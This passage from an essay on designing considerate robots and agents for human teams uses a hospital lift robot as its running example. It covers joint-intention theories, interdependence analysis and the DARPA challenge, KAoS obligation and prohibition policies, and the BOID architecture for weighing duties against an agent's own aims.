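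The axiom applies only to conflicts that the agent believes exist, so a robot with no information about the scan doesn't violate it by riding. When the robot does know, the axiom doesn't determine who gives way. Kate drops the spinach squares, but she would be just as consistent if she dropped her intention that Dan make lasagna and asked him to cook something else. Grosz and Kraus leave this choice to a process of reconciling intentions, which they assume every agent has. A robot that always reconciled its intentions by keeping its own ride and dropping the nurse's scan would satisfy the axiom, but it would no longer have the attitude towards her part that their shared plan requires.

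Grosz and Kraus argue that agents built to their specification will have Bratman's three features. They also believe that designers must build in the capacity to collaborate from the start and cannot add it later.

### Agreeing to give up some of one's own goals

In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argue that joint activity requires a "Basic Compact", a usually tacit agreement between the participants to take part and to do the work of coordinating.

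People who enter the compact commit to aligning their goals to some degree, which typically means that someone relaxes one of their own short-term goals so that longer-term goals can be met. They also commit to detecting and repairing misunderstandings, being reasonably predictable, and telling the others before they drop out. The compact can be weak or strong, and the participants have to keep renewing it. Even people in an angry argument are bound by it as long as they want the argument to continue.

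Klein and his colleagues retell the convoy example with two drivers called Alice and Bob. While Bob follows her, Alice drives more slowly than usual, doesn't weave through heavy traffic, and avoids a shorter route because it is too complicated for him to follow. The logic of joint persistent goals doesn't account for these sacrifices she makes for him.

Participants in a shared activity don't have to share longer-term goals. Klein and colleagues studied relay races, high-school football coaching and driving in traffic. Drivers may have nothing in common except that each wants to arrive safely, but Klein and colleagues think they still have a compact to follow the rules. Levesque and colleagues, by contrast, say that there is no teamwork in ordinary traffic. In the hospital, the compact could cover a visitor on crutches who needs the lift but shares no goal with the robot. A joint persistent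 goal about medicines could not cover her.

Participants can suspend parts of the compact in an emergency. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency blinkers to warn others that the usual expectations don't hold. Similarly, a robot carrying blood for an operation could flash a light and go first, provided that people on the ward understood the light and the robot didn't use it for routine deliveries such as clean sheets.

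Under the compact, the robot should not insist on its fastest route, or change its habits or go out of service without warning. It should sometimes wait for the lift, acknowledge a nurse's signal and check that she has understood its own. It should also hold back information when sharing it would interrupt her at a bad time. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which air traffic controllers interrupted pilots during a checklist and the pilots missed critical steps. A robot that announces every delay while a nurse is counting out doses could cause the same kind of error.

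It is less clear how a nurse and a robot could enter the compact, since the hospital bought the robot and told the staff to work with it. Klein and colleagues point out that a compact is hard to arrange by proxy. If somebody else tells Alice that Bob will follow her, Bob may not know whether she has agreed. Similarly, even if the hospital assures a nurse that its robots give way, she doesn't know whether this robot will wait for her now.

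### From a shared goal to a duty to help

One argument bases the duty to help on a shared goal. Suppose a hospital robot and a nurse share the goal of getting the ward's work done, and this depends on her taking a patient downstairs. If she is about to fail and the robot could prevent that, it has a reason to help her. But if a colleague can take the patient instead, the work no longer depends on her. The shared goal alone also gives the robot no reason to save her effort when she would manage anyway, as when she carries a blood sample downstairs herself. The argument therefore mostly doesn't cover soft dependencies, where help would make a partner's task easier but isn't necessary.

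Whether the robot is obliged to hold back or help also depends on how broadly the designer defines the goal. If the goal is to deliver medicines, it doesn't include the nurse's scan. If the goal is to care for the hospital's patients, it includes every staff member's tasks, and the robot could spend the whole day helping without delivering any medicines.

None of these accounts specifies how much help an agent owes. Bratman asks for help in some circumstances, and Klein and colleagues ask for some degree of alignment. Levesque and colleagues call the individual commitment in their theory fanatical, and suggest in a footnote that it would be better to let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one. A robot carrying something urgent when the nurse needs the lift has to compare the consequences of the two delays. Grosz and Kraus include a function for the cost of an action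 in their notation, but a designer would still have to supply the numbers. *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) treats helping as a problem of making decisions under a shared plan.

*Cooperation* argues that sharing an intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting cooperatively. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro objects that existing theories can explain duets and house-painting but not activities on the scale of Wikipedia, where many participants may not be committed to the success of the whole. In this respect, a large hospital is more like Wikipedia than like a duet. A night porter may unload the robot only because it is his job, but it would be odd if the robot therefore owed him less consideration.

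"Must help" may express an obligation or only describe what someone with the right intentions would do. Gilbert (2022) defends the first view in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*. She argues that people who act together are jointly committed, which explains why they have obligations to each other and why nobody may leave early without the others' agreement. Bratman prefers to keep obligation and intention apart. In his view, people who act together may have obligations, and others may criticise them for not meeting those obligations, but an obligation explains what someone does only if it leads them to form an intention.

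Bratman's distinction is the more useful one for machines. A hospital rule that robots must yield the lift to nurses gives a nurse grounds to complain to the hospital, but it won't change what a robot does unless the robot's software responds to the rule. Engineers can connect obligations to the robot's behavior by encoding them as policies it has to follow.

The robot probably doesn't need intentions in the full human sense. In SharedPlans, an intention is a stored commitment that rules out some options and makes the agent plan again if the action fails, and a program can have that. *Cooperative Human–Robot Planning with Team Reasoning* (Hakli, 2016) proposes that agents construct a plan for the whole group and then derive their own parts from it. If the group plan gave the nurse the lift at ten o'clock, the robot's own plan would leave the lift free, and the robot would need no separate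 motive for waiting. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) questions the usual strategy of explaining joint action by special shared intentions and develops a notion of collective goals that doesn't assume any such mental states.

Joint commitment is harder to establish because it also depends on the nurse. Levesque and colleagues hold that suspicion at any level rules it out, since the two parties no longer mutually believe they share the goal. A nurse who has once had to wait in the basement with a patient may well be suspicious of the robot. She still needs the lift just as much, so a hospital that wants its robots to give way should require them to do so whether or not staff trust them.

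## Finding the dependencies that should affect an agent's decisions

Before a hospital can require its robots to give way to staff, somebody has to work out where a robot's choices affect what the staff can do. Most designers would think of the lift, but they might miss the nurse who puts off a medicine round because she doesn't know when the robot will arrive. Johnson and colleagues' 2014 paper presents interdependence analysis, a method for finding such cases during design. Designers make a table of who could help whom with each part of a job, choose which of these relationships to support, and build something that supports them. They then check whether it has disturbed any of the other relationships, and return to the table if it has.

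### Rating who can perform and who can support

Designers begin by breaking the job into tasks and subtasks, as they would for any machine. They then list the capacities each subtask requires, including what someone has to sense, recognise, decide and do. To fetch a coffee mug from another office, for example, a robot has to find its way there, open the door, recognise the mug and pick it up.

The designers then list the ways the team could divide the work. In each alternative, one participant is the performer, who does the main part of the subtask, and the others are supporters, who may be able to help. The designers swap these roles to get the next alternative, so a person who supports the robot in one set of columns performs the subtask in another.

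Finally, they give each participant a colour for every required capacity. The colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Can give help that the work cannot proceed without |
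| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

A robot is rated yellow as a performer if it sometimes fails to recognise the mug, and a person who could point out the mug is rated yellow as a supporter. A robot that can lift 50 pounds is rated orange if the load is heavier, and a robot that has no means of opening a door is rated red.

Designers can use the colours to identify hard and soft relationships. A relationship is hard wherever a performer lacks a capacity that a supporter can supply. Soft relationships occur where a supporter could make an unreliable performer more reliable, or could speed up work that the performer can already do. The table can therefore include help that the job doesn't strictly require, which a list of task dependencies would leave out.

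The number of ratings also grows quickly. If n participants take turns as the performer while all the others support, each required capacity needs n² ratings. That is four for a nurse and a robot, and 100 for a ward with ten people and robots in total. Designers can reduce the number by rating roles, such as "nurse" or "porter", instead of individuals.

### A robot that asks for help

Johnson and his co-authors took part of their approach from an older system in which the robot asked a person questions. *Collaborative Control* (Fong, 2001) treats the operator of a remotely driven vehicle as a resource for the robot. *Robot as Partner* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur) describes the kind of situation the system was for. A robot is driving forward when its range sensors give conflicting information about whether there is an obstacle ahead. If it waits for the path to clear, it may wait indefinitely.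 A detour may use too many resources, and driving on may damage the robot. Fong's robot can also send the operator a camera image and ask, "Can I drive through?"

This is a single row in the interdependence analysis table. The robot can avoid obstacles but is not fully reliable at judging whether one is passable, so it is marked yellow as the performer. The operator could make that judgement more reliable, so they are marked yellow as the supporter.

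From rows like this one, designers derive three kinds of requirement, each of which applies to both partners:

- **Observability** means making relevant aspects of one's own state and knowledge visible to others, and being able to interpret what they make visible.
- **Predictability** means acting regularly enough for others to rely on it when they plan, and taking their likely actions into account in one's own plans.
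- **Directability** means being able to influence what others do and letting them influence oneself, through anything from an order to a warning.

When the robot meets an obstacle, the operator must be able to see it, the robot must ask the operator before driving on, and the answer must change what the robot does. Designers should provide only as much of each property as their chosen relationships need, because a partner can receive too much information.

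The second half of predictability is the closest thing in the 2014 paper to the 2010 requirement of consideration. It is a weaker requirement because the rival courier's robot would also meet it.

A designer can fill in the table correctly and still choose a mechanism that gives a partner too little information. Fong met his requirements with a handheld computer that showed the image and a yes-or-no question, which Johnson and colleagues call "clearly a sufficient solution". In *Robot, asker of questions* (Fong, Thorpe and Baur, 2003), eight volunteers each used it to drive a robot around a cluttered laboratory for about an hour. The researchers provoked some of the robot's questions by feeding it false temperature readings or secretly stalling its motors. One volunteer said that the question about driving through needed more detail about what the robot would drive through. The researchers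 had assumed that the camera image would make this obvious, and concluded that they should mark the obstacle or the intended route on it.

The volunteers also grew tired of answering. When the robot stopped because of a supposed rise in temperature and asked for a new safety limit, one of them set it "really high so I won't be bothered again". Another ignored the robot until it would not move without an answer. Some dropped whatever they were doing as soon as a question appeared, while others avoided the questions for long periods when driving was difficult. Fong and colleagues wanted to learn how people work with such a robot, so they observed and interviewed the volunteers and did not measure performance. The study had only eight people in one laboratory, so it can't show how common these reactions are, but it shows that each question is a burden on the operator.

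The colours don't show the burden of repeated requests. An operator who can recognise an obstacle is yellow as a supporter whether the robot has asked once or forty times. Fong's software had to handle that burden separately. Fong and colleagues explain that a person can attend to only one request at a time, so the software chose which question to show by properties such as its priority, its expiry time and the expertise it required. The robot also used a model of the user to decide whether asking was likely to be useful. If no answer came in time, the robot could decide for itself.

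In Fong's model, the person fills gaps in the robot's abilities. Johnson and his co-authors extend it so that the robot can also fill gaps in the person's, and either can help with any part of the other's work, including sensing and physical action. They mention holding a door open for another person and telling a friend that a bookshop has the book she is looking for. This extension makes the method useful for consideration because a designer can now look for places where the person performs a task and the robot supports them.

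### The lift as a table

To include the nurse's needs, the designer has to list her tasks in the table as well as the robot's. If the first column contains only "deliver medicines", the patient's scan will not appear anywhere, however carefully the designer rates the robot.

The following table covers one robot and one nurse. The ratings are hypothetical, and a hospital would have to check them on the ward.

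| Task | Required capacity | Performer | Supporter | Relationship | What the robot has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a patient in a bed to a scan | Use of the lift | Nurse: orange | Robot: orange | Hard | Whether to wait or ride |
| Take a patient in a bed to a scan | Knowing when the lift will be free | Nurse: yellow | Robot: yellow | Soft | Whether to tell her about its next trip, and when |
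| Take a blood sample to the laboratory | Carrying the sample | Nurse: green | Robot: green | Soft | Whether to make the detour |
| Deliver medicines | Finding the way to the ward | Robot: green | Nurse: red | None | Nothing |
| Deliver medicines | Unloading | Robot: orange | Nurse: orange | Hard | When to call her |

In the first row, the nurse is orange because she can operate the lift but can't use it while the robot has it. The robot supports her by staying out of the lift. This stretches the method slightly, since the supporters in the 2014 paper's examples contribute something, such as strength or information. A designer who doesn't count holding back as support could easily miss the conflict over the lift, because the robot has no skill that the nurse lacks.

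In the fourth row, the designer has no decision to make about the nurse. The robot can find its own way, and she is rated red as a supporter because its navigation software doesn't accept guidance from her. If the manufacturer later let staff mark blocked corridors on the robot's map, her rating would change and the designer would have to review the row.

In the other rows, the robot has to decide whether to provide support, because doing so uses time or power or can come at a bad moment. Waiting for the lift delays the delivery, a detour uses battery power, and a message may interrupt the nurse while she is counting out doses. Where support takes almost no time or power, the designer can remove the decision. A screen beside the lift that always displays the robot's next trip would give the nurse the information in the second row without the robot having to work out whether she wanted it.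 This would be considerate design rather than a considerate decision by the robot, because the screen is the same whether or not anyone needs it.

Another alternative is to swap the roles for the blood sample, so that the robot performs the task and the nurse supports it. The robot can carry the sample but can't pick it up, so she has to hand it over. The robot's offer saves her a trip to the basement but creates a new hard dependency. If she is with a patient when the robot arrives, either the robot or the patient has to wait.

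Ratings also depend on the situation. When the nurse has no bed to move, her dependency on the lift is only soft. To treat her differently in the two situations, the robot must be able to tell them apart. The designer can identify the information it needs by asking what would change each colour. Here, the robot must be able to tell whether she is moving a patient who can't use the stairs, which is the variable d from the changed-dependence test.

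The full set of requirements for the first row might look like this:

| Requirement | What the nurse needs from the robot | What the robot needs from the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | A sign that it is waiting for her | Notice that she has a patient to move |
| Predictability | The same response whenever the situation is the same | A reasonable estimate of when she will reach the lift |
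| Directability | A way to ask for the lift or to let the robot go first | A way to learn that she has finished with the lift, so that it can continue |

If one of these is missing, the robot's decision may not help the nurse. Suppose the robot waits in the basement without signalling that it is waiting. The nurse may assume that it has taken the lift, as robots usually do, and push the bed to another lift at the far end of the building. The robot has then delayed its delivery for her, and her patient is still late.

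### Picking up a hose in a simulation

The best-known use of interdependence analysis was in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held in June 2013 as the first stage of a programme to develop robots for disaster response. According to Robohub's *DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge results* (2013), 26 teams from eight countries qualified, and the six best were to receive a real Atlas humanoid robot for the next stage.

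In the first stage, teams controlled a simulated Atlas robot with 28 powered joints. It had to walk across mud, hills and debris; drive a car along a road with obstacles; and pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. Each team attempted five versions of every task without seeing them beforehand, with thirty minutes for each attempt. DARPA ranked the teams mainly by how much of the tasks they completed, and also by speed and how little data they sent. Signals between the operator and the robot took at least half a second.

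DARPA limited the data to encourage teams to make their robots more autonomous. The team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which included Johnson, accepted a penalty for sending more data so that the operator could take part in the work. Johnson and colleagues describe how the team applied the table to the task of picking up the hose, and how different ratings led to different designs.

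The operator couldn't help the robot keep its balance, because any correction would arrive half a second late. The robot had to walk reliably by itself, so the team put a lot of effort into its walking software. The operator could easily recognise the hose once the interface displayed video, so the team didn't write software to recognise it. Either the operator or the robot could position the hand for the grasp, but neither was fully reliable, so the team kept both options. Only the operator could check whether the hand had closed on the hose.

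The robot still needed to know where the hose was, so the operator dragged a virtual hose onto the image of the real one. The robot used the virtual hose's position to plan its steps. If the robot's estimate of its own position was slightly wrong, the virtual hose drifted away from the real one on the screen, and the operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back. During the five hose runs, the operator made 34 such adjustments after first placing the virtual hose.

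The operator controlled each arm by moving a virtual copy of it, which turned red when the real arm couldn't reach the position. This method accounted for 99 per cent of the arm commands in the hose runs. For the remaining 1 per cent, the operator used separate controls for each joint, which the team had kept. A designer who removed rarely used features would have removed these controls, but Johnson and his co-authors write that the team would have failed three of the five runs without them.

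### The script that shut the operator out

The team also tried to automate the grasp completely by recording the sequence of actions from a successful attempt and having the robot replay it. This failed repeatedly because the robot didn't always place its hand correctly and couldn't check its grasp. The operator could have checked it, but the script left no opportunity to do so. The ratings in the table already showed both of the robot's limitations.

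The team first made the robot observable and predictable by playing the script one step at a time and displaying what the robot was about to do. The operator could then see a mistake coming but could only abort the script, after which the team had to record a new one. The final version made the robot directable by also letting the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

In the competition, the team used an average of ten scripts in each of the five hose runs. Half ran without intervention. In an average run, the scripts paused nine times for the operator to check them, and the operator made seven corrections. Even so, 8 of the 50 scripts did not do what they were supposed to. The team recovered from all eight failures by retrying, making adjustments or using a different approach.

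These counts show that the operator used the controls the team had built. If every intervention was necessary, full automation would have had trouble with about half the scripts, but some pauses may have been precautions to verify steps that could have been fine. The episode also shows more about how the robot depended on the operator than about how the operator depended on the robot. It is another case of considerate design, because people had built the pauses and corrections into the script and the robot didn't itself decide to wait when the operator needed time to look.

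### What the win can and cannot support

IHMC won with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology third with 34. The penalty for sending more data was small, as IHMC scored 95 on the data measure against Worcester's 99.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the score to resilience, and their robot's mishaps make this plausible. It fell 12 times, as did Worcester's, so IHMC's lead, at least over Worcester, didn't come from falling less often. During one driving run, the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back away from a building. The automatic method of engaging reverse failed because the jolt had moved the robot out of position, but the operator could see what was wrong and shifted the gear another way.

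The competition was not a controlled comparison, because the teams also had different walking software, operators and staff, any of which could account for some of the 13 points between first and second place. To isolate the effect of interdependence analysis, researchers would have to give similar teams the same robot and have only some of them use the method, which nobody did in the challenge. The people who reported the success had also invented the method, and they accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. They claim that it gives designers a repeatable procedure and a way to judge what they build. It may also have saved some of the team's nine months of preparation by letting them decide early not to work on recognising the hose.

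The method kept developing after the challenge. IHMC competed for about three years, through the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, which had eight tasks. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes refinements that helped the designers connect the theory of human-machine interaction to what they built and the data they collected. It also acknowledges that the competition schedule limited how extensively the team could experiment, so the later work has the same gap in evidence.

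The colours in an agent's table record whether help is necessary, improves reliability or saves effort, but they do not show which dependency the agent should act on first. A controlled study would not settle that either. Suppose a porter needs the lift to move an empty bed into storage, while a nurse on another floor is about to unload medicines meant for a different ward. The porter's dependency on the lift is hard, but the bed can wait until the evening. The nurse can read the labels herself and will usually notice the mistake, so a warning from the robot would only make her work more reliable. If the robot dealt with the porter's orange entry before the nurse's yellow one, it would clear the lift for the bed before warning the nurse.

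## Encoding consideration as obligations and prohibitions

A hospital can write and rank rules to decide in advance which dependencies its robots act on and which come first. A rule that forbids an action produces restraint, and a rule that requires one produces impelled help. In the mid-1990s, Bradshaw and his colleagues at IHMC began building KAoS, a system for such rules, which they call policies.

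### Four kinds of policy

KAoS has four types of policy, which Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues set out in *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004). Authorisations permit or forbid an action, and obligations require an action or waive the requirement.

| Type | Effect | Example for the lift robot |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorisation | Permits an action | It may use the staff lift |
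| Negative authorisation | Forbids an action | It may not enter the lift while a nurse with a bed is waiting |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | It must chime before it leaves the lift |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | It need not chime at night |

A waiver is weaker than a ban. Under the last policy in the table, the robot may still chime at night, so staff who want silence have to forbid the chime. An obligation also needs a trigger, which can be an event, such as a nurse pressing a call button, or a state, such as the lift being out of order.

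In *Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues show how KAoS enforces a policy, using the example of robots that must beep before they move. The designer first defines "robot", "beep" and "move" in a shared vocabulary, then uses menus to write the policy as a sentence in near-ordinary English. KAoS checks the policy against existing ones and sends it to a "guard", a program on each robot. When a robot is about to move, the enforcement software intercepts the movement and queries the guard, so the robot beeps first.

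The designer could have put the beep in the robot's own movement code, but other people would have trouble finding it there, and a hospital often can't change a manufacturer's code. With a guard, the robot's program doesn't need to contain anything about beeping.

A robot that beeps in an empty corridor is an example of considerate design, like the robot that pauses at every lift. A policy passes the changed-dependence test only if the partner's need is among its conditions, as it is in the ban on entering the lift. The robot's own program may still have no information about nurses. In that case the guard makes the robot's behaviour depend on their needs, so a tester should examine the robot and its guard together.

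An obligation to help and a prohibition can also work together. In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues drafted policies for the Personal Satellite Assistant, a softball-sized flying robot that NASA was developing to help astronauts. The robot must signal for a set number of seconds before it moves more than a set distance, and it is prohibited from moving until it has done so. The signal is useful only because the robot stays still long enough for an astronaut to get out of the way.

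KAoS can detect three kinds of conflict between policies: one permits what another forbids, one requires what another waives, or one requires what another forbids. Designers give each policy a priority, and the one with the highest priority applies when policies conflict.

### From a duty of the team to duties of its members

Some duties are too broad to assign to one team member in advance. A crew on Mars has to keep everyone safe, but no single astronaut or rover can carry out an action called "ensure safety". The action needed, and who is best placed to take it, depend on what has gone wrong. Van Diggelen and his co-authors therefore make safety a collective obligation and add policies that turn it into duties for individual members.

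They tested these policies in a simulation with five astronauts and two rovers. Benny and Brenda are collecting rocks when Benny's spacesuit fails and he is at risk of hypothermia. If the team has a leader, Herman, the policies produce these steps:

1. Brenda sees the suit fail. Members must tell their leader when something triggers the team's obligation, so she notifies Herman.
2. A leader must adopt the team's obligations as his own. Herman now has an individual duty to ensure safety.
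3. A leader may make plans. Herman decides that a rover will bring Benny to the habitat, Albert will operate on him and Anne will nurse him. He adds a rule that this sequence "counts as" ensuring safety in this situation.
4. A leader may ask members to act. Herman asks the rover first and waits for it to report that it has finished before he asks Albert, and then does the same with Anne.

Herman has met his obligation once the plan is complete, even though others did all the physical work. In KAoS, an agent complies if the required action happens before the deadline, no matter who performs it.

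When there is no leader, Brenda has to notify the whole team because she can't ensure safety herself. The simulation sends her message to all six teammates, including Benny. Any agent that can meet the obligation must then volunteer to lead, and the system accepts only the first to register, Anne. She sends the whole team the three tasks and their required order. Each task becomes a small collective obligation, and whoever can do it volunteers. After the rover announces that Benny is in the habitat, Albert operates. Another policy stops members from passing on an alarm that a teammate has already sent them, since they could otherwise alert each other indefinitely.

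Van Diggelen and colleagues don't claim that either arrangement is better in general. A leader can choose the best member for each job, and having one makes it easier to establish who was responsible when something goes wrong. But the team may stop functioning if the leader is unavailable, and reporting to someone far away takes time.

Members' obligations to inform each other also depend on the arrangement. Normally, an agent that finishes a task must inform whoever requested it. If the agent knows who acts next, it must inform that agent, and a higher-priority policy waives its obligation to inform the requester. For example, a robot that has delivered medicine to a hospital ward might notify the nurse who will give it, but not the pharmacist who sent it.

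These policies serve much the same purpose as the convoy drivers' joint persistent goals, but they don't require an agent to have beliefs about its partners' beliefs, so a simple delivery robot could follow them. They can also give a duty to a member that has no task of its own, as Johnson and colleagues wanted. For example, an idle robot on the third floor that detects a broken lift would have to tell the nurse in charge, even though the robot doesn't need the lift.

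The simulation shows that the policies can generate a sensible sequence of actions in one emergency. The astronauts were programs too, so the simulation is not evidence about how people would respond to such a team. Every action succeeded, and Van Diggelen and colleagues left failures and replanning for later work. If the rover had broken down on its way to the habitat, none of these policies would have made it tell anyone, and Albert would have kept waiting for his cue.

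### Saying that one will be late

An earlier set of KAoS policies did cover failure. Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues (2008), in *Progress Appraisal as a Challenging Element of Coordination*, describe a field exercise in which two people and seven robots surveyed a port and then searched for an intruder. A robot had to acknowledge each command it accepted and tell the person who gave it when the task was complete, aborted or failed. During a continuous task, like a search, the robot also had to report changes, such as finding the object or losing it again.

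Other policies protected people who had not given the command. If a commander took over a robot that a lieutenant was using, the robot had to tell the lieutenant, who would otherwise have been confused by what it did next. Robots also had to tell their teammates when a joint task ended or the team gave up its goal.

Feltovich and colleagues also waived some reports. Someone steering a robot by remote control sends many commands and can see their effects, so constant acknowledgements would be annoying. The waiver takes the partner's situation into account, because the robot doesn't report what the person already knows.

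None of these policies applied to a robot that was still working but had fallen behind. Feltovich and colleagues wanted robots to report that they were struggling or delayed, but left this for future work. They illustrate the value of such reports with a traveller, Joe, who has arranged to share a rental car with a colleague and calls ahead when his flight is delayed. The delay is short, so the colleague gets something to eat and waits. If it had been long, they might have travelled separately. The colleague needs to know how late Joe will be to decide whether to wait.

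A policy for the hospital robot could read: "If you expect to arrive more than ten minutes after the time you last gave the nurse, send her the new time." The difficulty is in forming that expectation. Feltovich and colleagues point out that machines may have very detailed information about their internal functions without being able to tell what it implies for the future. A robot waiting for the lift can measure its battery charge precisely but have no estimate of when the lift will come. It could compare its progress with earlier trips. If it usually reaches the second floor within four minutes and is still in the basement after ten, it has reason to send the message.

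### Duties against the agent's own aims

KAoS imposes policies on an agent from outside. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) instead describes how an agent could resolve conflicts between its obligations and its own aims as part of its reasoning. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Intentions are the results of earlier decisions, and desires are what the agent itself wants, such as a quick delivery.

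Each component contains rules of the form "if φ, then w". The agent starts with its observations and adds conclusions one at a time. If E is the set of conclusions so far, a rule can apply only if

φ ∈ E and ¬w ∉ E.

A rule applies only if the set contains its condition and does not already contain the opposite of its conclusion. Whichever rule applies first blocks later rules that contradict it. Each time another component adds a conclusion, the agent goes back to its beliefs to see what follows, and it stops when no rule adds anything.

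Suppose the robot has an obligation, "if a nurse is waiting with a patient, don't ride", and a desire, "ride". If obligations come first and a nurse is waiting, the robot concludes that it should not ride, and this blocks the desire. If nobody is waiting, the obligation doesn't apply and the robot rides, so the nurse's need changes the robot's decision. If desires come first, the robot rides whether or not a nurse is waiting.

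There are 24 ways to order the four components. Broersen and colleagues consider the six that start with beliefs, because an agent that put its desires before its beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. Such a robot might conclude that the lift was free because it wanted to use it. They call an agent social if its obligations override its desires and selfish if its desires override its obligations. The table shows what the robot would do under each order when a nurse is waiting.

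| Order | Type | If it has no plan for this lift yet | If it already intends to ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, obligations, intentions, desires | Social | Waits | Waits |
| Beliefs, obligations, desires, intentions | Social | Waits | Waits |
| Beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | Social | Waits | Rides |
| Beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations | Selfish | Rides | Rides |
| Beliefs, desires, intentions, obligations | Selfish | Rides | Rides |
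| Beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions | Selfish | Rides | Rides |

In the third row, a robot that counts as social still leaves the nurse waiting, because it committed to the ride before it learned about her. Broersen and colleagues let intentions override obligations in some agents to make their behaviour stable. In their example, someone who intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit his mother goes to the cinema unless he reconsiders. Delivery robots usually plan their trips in advance, so a designer who chose this order would also need to specify when the robot must reconsider, for example when a nurse calls the lift for a patient.

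Broersen and colleagues programmed a prototype and worked through short verbal examples like the one about the cinema. These show that the order of the components can change a decision, but not how well any order would work on a ward.

### Two rules that conflict

The hospital might give its robot one rule that restrains it and one that impels it to help:

- **Restraint:** While a member of staff is waiting for the lift with a patient in a bed, the robot must not enter it.
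- **Impelled help:** When a nurse gives the robot an urgent blood sample, the robot must take the next lift down to the laboratory.

On the third floor, a nurse puts an urgent sample in the robot's tray. The robot reaches the lift just as a colleague of hers arrives with a patient in a bed. The second rule requires the robot to enter, but the first forbids it.

KAoS could detect this conflict when the hospital adds the rules, since both are about entering the lift. The conflict would be harder to detect if the second rule were "deliver the sample within fifteen minutes". Whether the rules conflict would then depend on where the laboratory is and how long the bed will occupy the lift, which neither rule specifies. Researchers are still working on conflicts between what policies require and what they permit. *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023)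 addresses a gap in how such conflicts had been analysed for one policy language.

If the first rule has priority, the patient goes down and the sample waits, and if the second does, the reverse happens. *Precedence*, a page of notes from the computing department at Imperial College London, lists two general ways to settle such cases. One is to always give priority to prohibitions, but this allows no exceptions, even if the blood comes from someone who is bleeding heavily. The other is to give priority to the more specific rule, which is often intuitive but doesn't help here, because neither rule is a special case of the other.

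The order of components in BOID doesn't help either, since both rules are obligations. The designer can rank the individual rules, or the robot can work out each possible outcome in full and then choose between them. Broersen and colleagues explain the reason for the second approach with a borrowed example. Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and he must tell Bob if he isn't going to do Bob's task. This duty doesn't exist until Al decides not to do Bob's task, but the prospect of it should influence his decision. Similarly, if the robot had to warn the nurse whenever an urgent sample was going to be late, waiting for the bed would also mean interrupting her, perhaps while she was treating the patient whose blood it was.

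How the agent should then choose remains open. Broersen and colleagues list several methods, including random choice, and say all of them have drawbacks.

Any fixed ranking will be wrong in some cases. The robot should wait if the bed needs the lift for one minute and the laboratory can use the sample at any time in the next hour, but it should take the lift if the patient is going to a routine scan and surgeons can't operate until they have the blood result. A ranking gives the same answer in both cases because it ignores how long a delay lasts and how much harm it does. The hospital can add exceptions, but each one covers only a situation that somebody thought of. KAoS includes a component, Kaa, that can change policies when it calculates that the change is worthwhile and no authorised person is available to decide, but Kaa needs numerical values for the outcomes.

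### Rules people can read and needs nobody listed

Written rules still have practical advantages. A ward manager can read the first rule and understand why the robot waited. The hospital can change the rule while the robots are running and apply it to machines from several manufacturers. Because the guard is separate from the robot's program, the rule still applies if that program has a bug.

Restraint is easier to enforce than help. A guard can stop a robot from entering the lift, but it can't make a robot carry a sample if the robot's tray is full or its manufacturer never programmed it to accept samples.

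The rules also cover only the dependencies they list. A visitor on crutches isn't a member of staff and has no bed, so the robot may take the lift ahead of her without breaking either rule. The hospital could replace the first rule with "give way to anyone who needs the lift more than you do". That would cover her, but the robot would then have to judge how much each person needed the lift, which the specific rule had made unnecessary. In *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, Feltovich and colleagues recall Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that could not break a few simple laws. The robots often did the wrong thing anyway, because it was hard to work out which law took priority or what counted as harm.

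Researchers who study policies still regard such problems as open. In *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Vos, Fornara and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, law and ethics at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They list conflicts between policies and the question of when an agent may deviate from one among the main challenges. They also distinguish between checking whether an agent complies with a policy and checking whether the policy represents what the people affected by it need. The lift robot would pass the first check, but its policy would fail the second because it leaves the visitor on crutches waiting.

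A deviation can reveal this kind of gap. De Vos and colleagues note that breaking a policy may be justified if the policy left out something that the informal norm behind it allows. They mention "break-the-glass" arrangements, which let healthcare staff override a restriction in an emergency. A hospital could allow similar overrides of the lift rules and record each use. If porters kept overriding the rules for visitors on crutches, the designer would know to add an exception for those visitors.

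One of the seminar's four working groups discussed agents that interact and reason with people through large language models. A robot with such a model might be able to apply "give way to anyone who needs the lift more" to the visitor even if nobody has defined need, but the hospital couldn't inspect the model's judgement as easily as it can read a rule. A designer could let the model decide whether to wait and add a guard that blocks any ride the first rule forbids. The nurse with the bed would then get the lift even if the model misjudged her need. The guard wouldn't protect the visitor from the same mistake, because it has no rule about her.

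## Deciding when to yield and when to help within a shared plan

A robot can estimate how much each of its options would hinder the team and choose the one that hinders it least, instead of following a fixed ranking of rules. The arithmetic is simple, but it requires numbers for things the robot may not know, including whether the nurse wants the lift.

### Three minutes against eight

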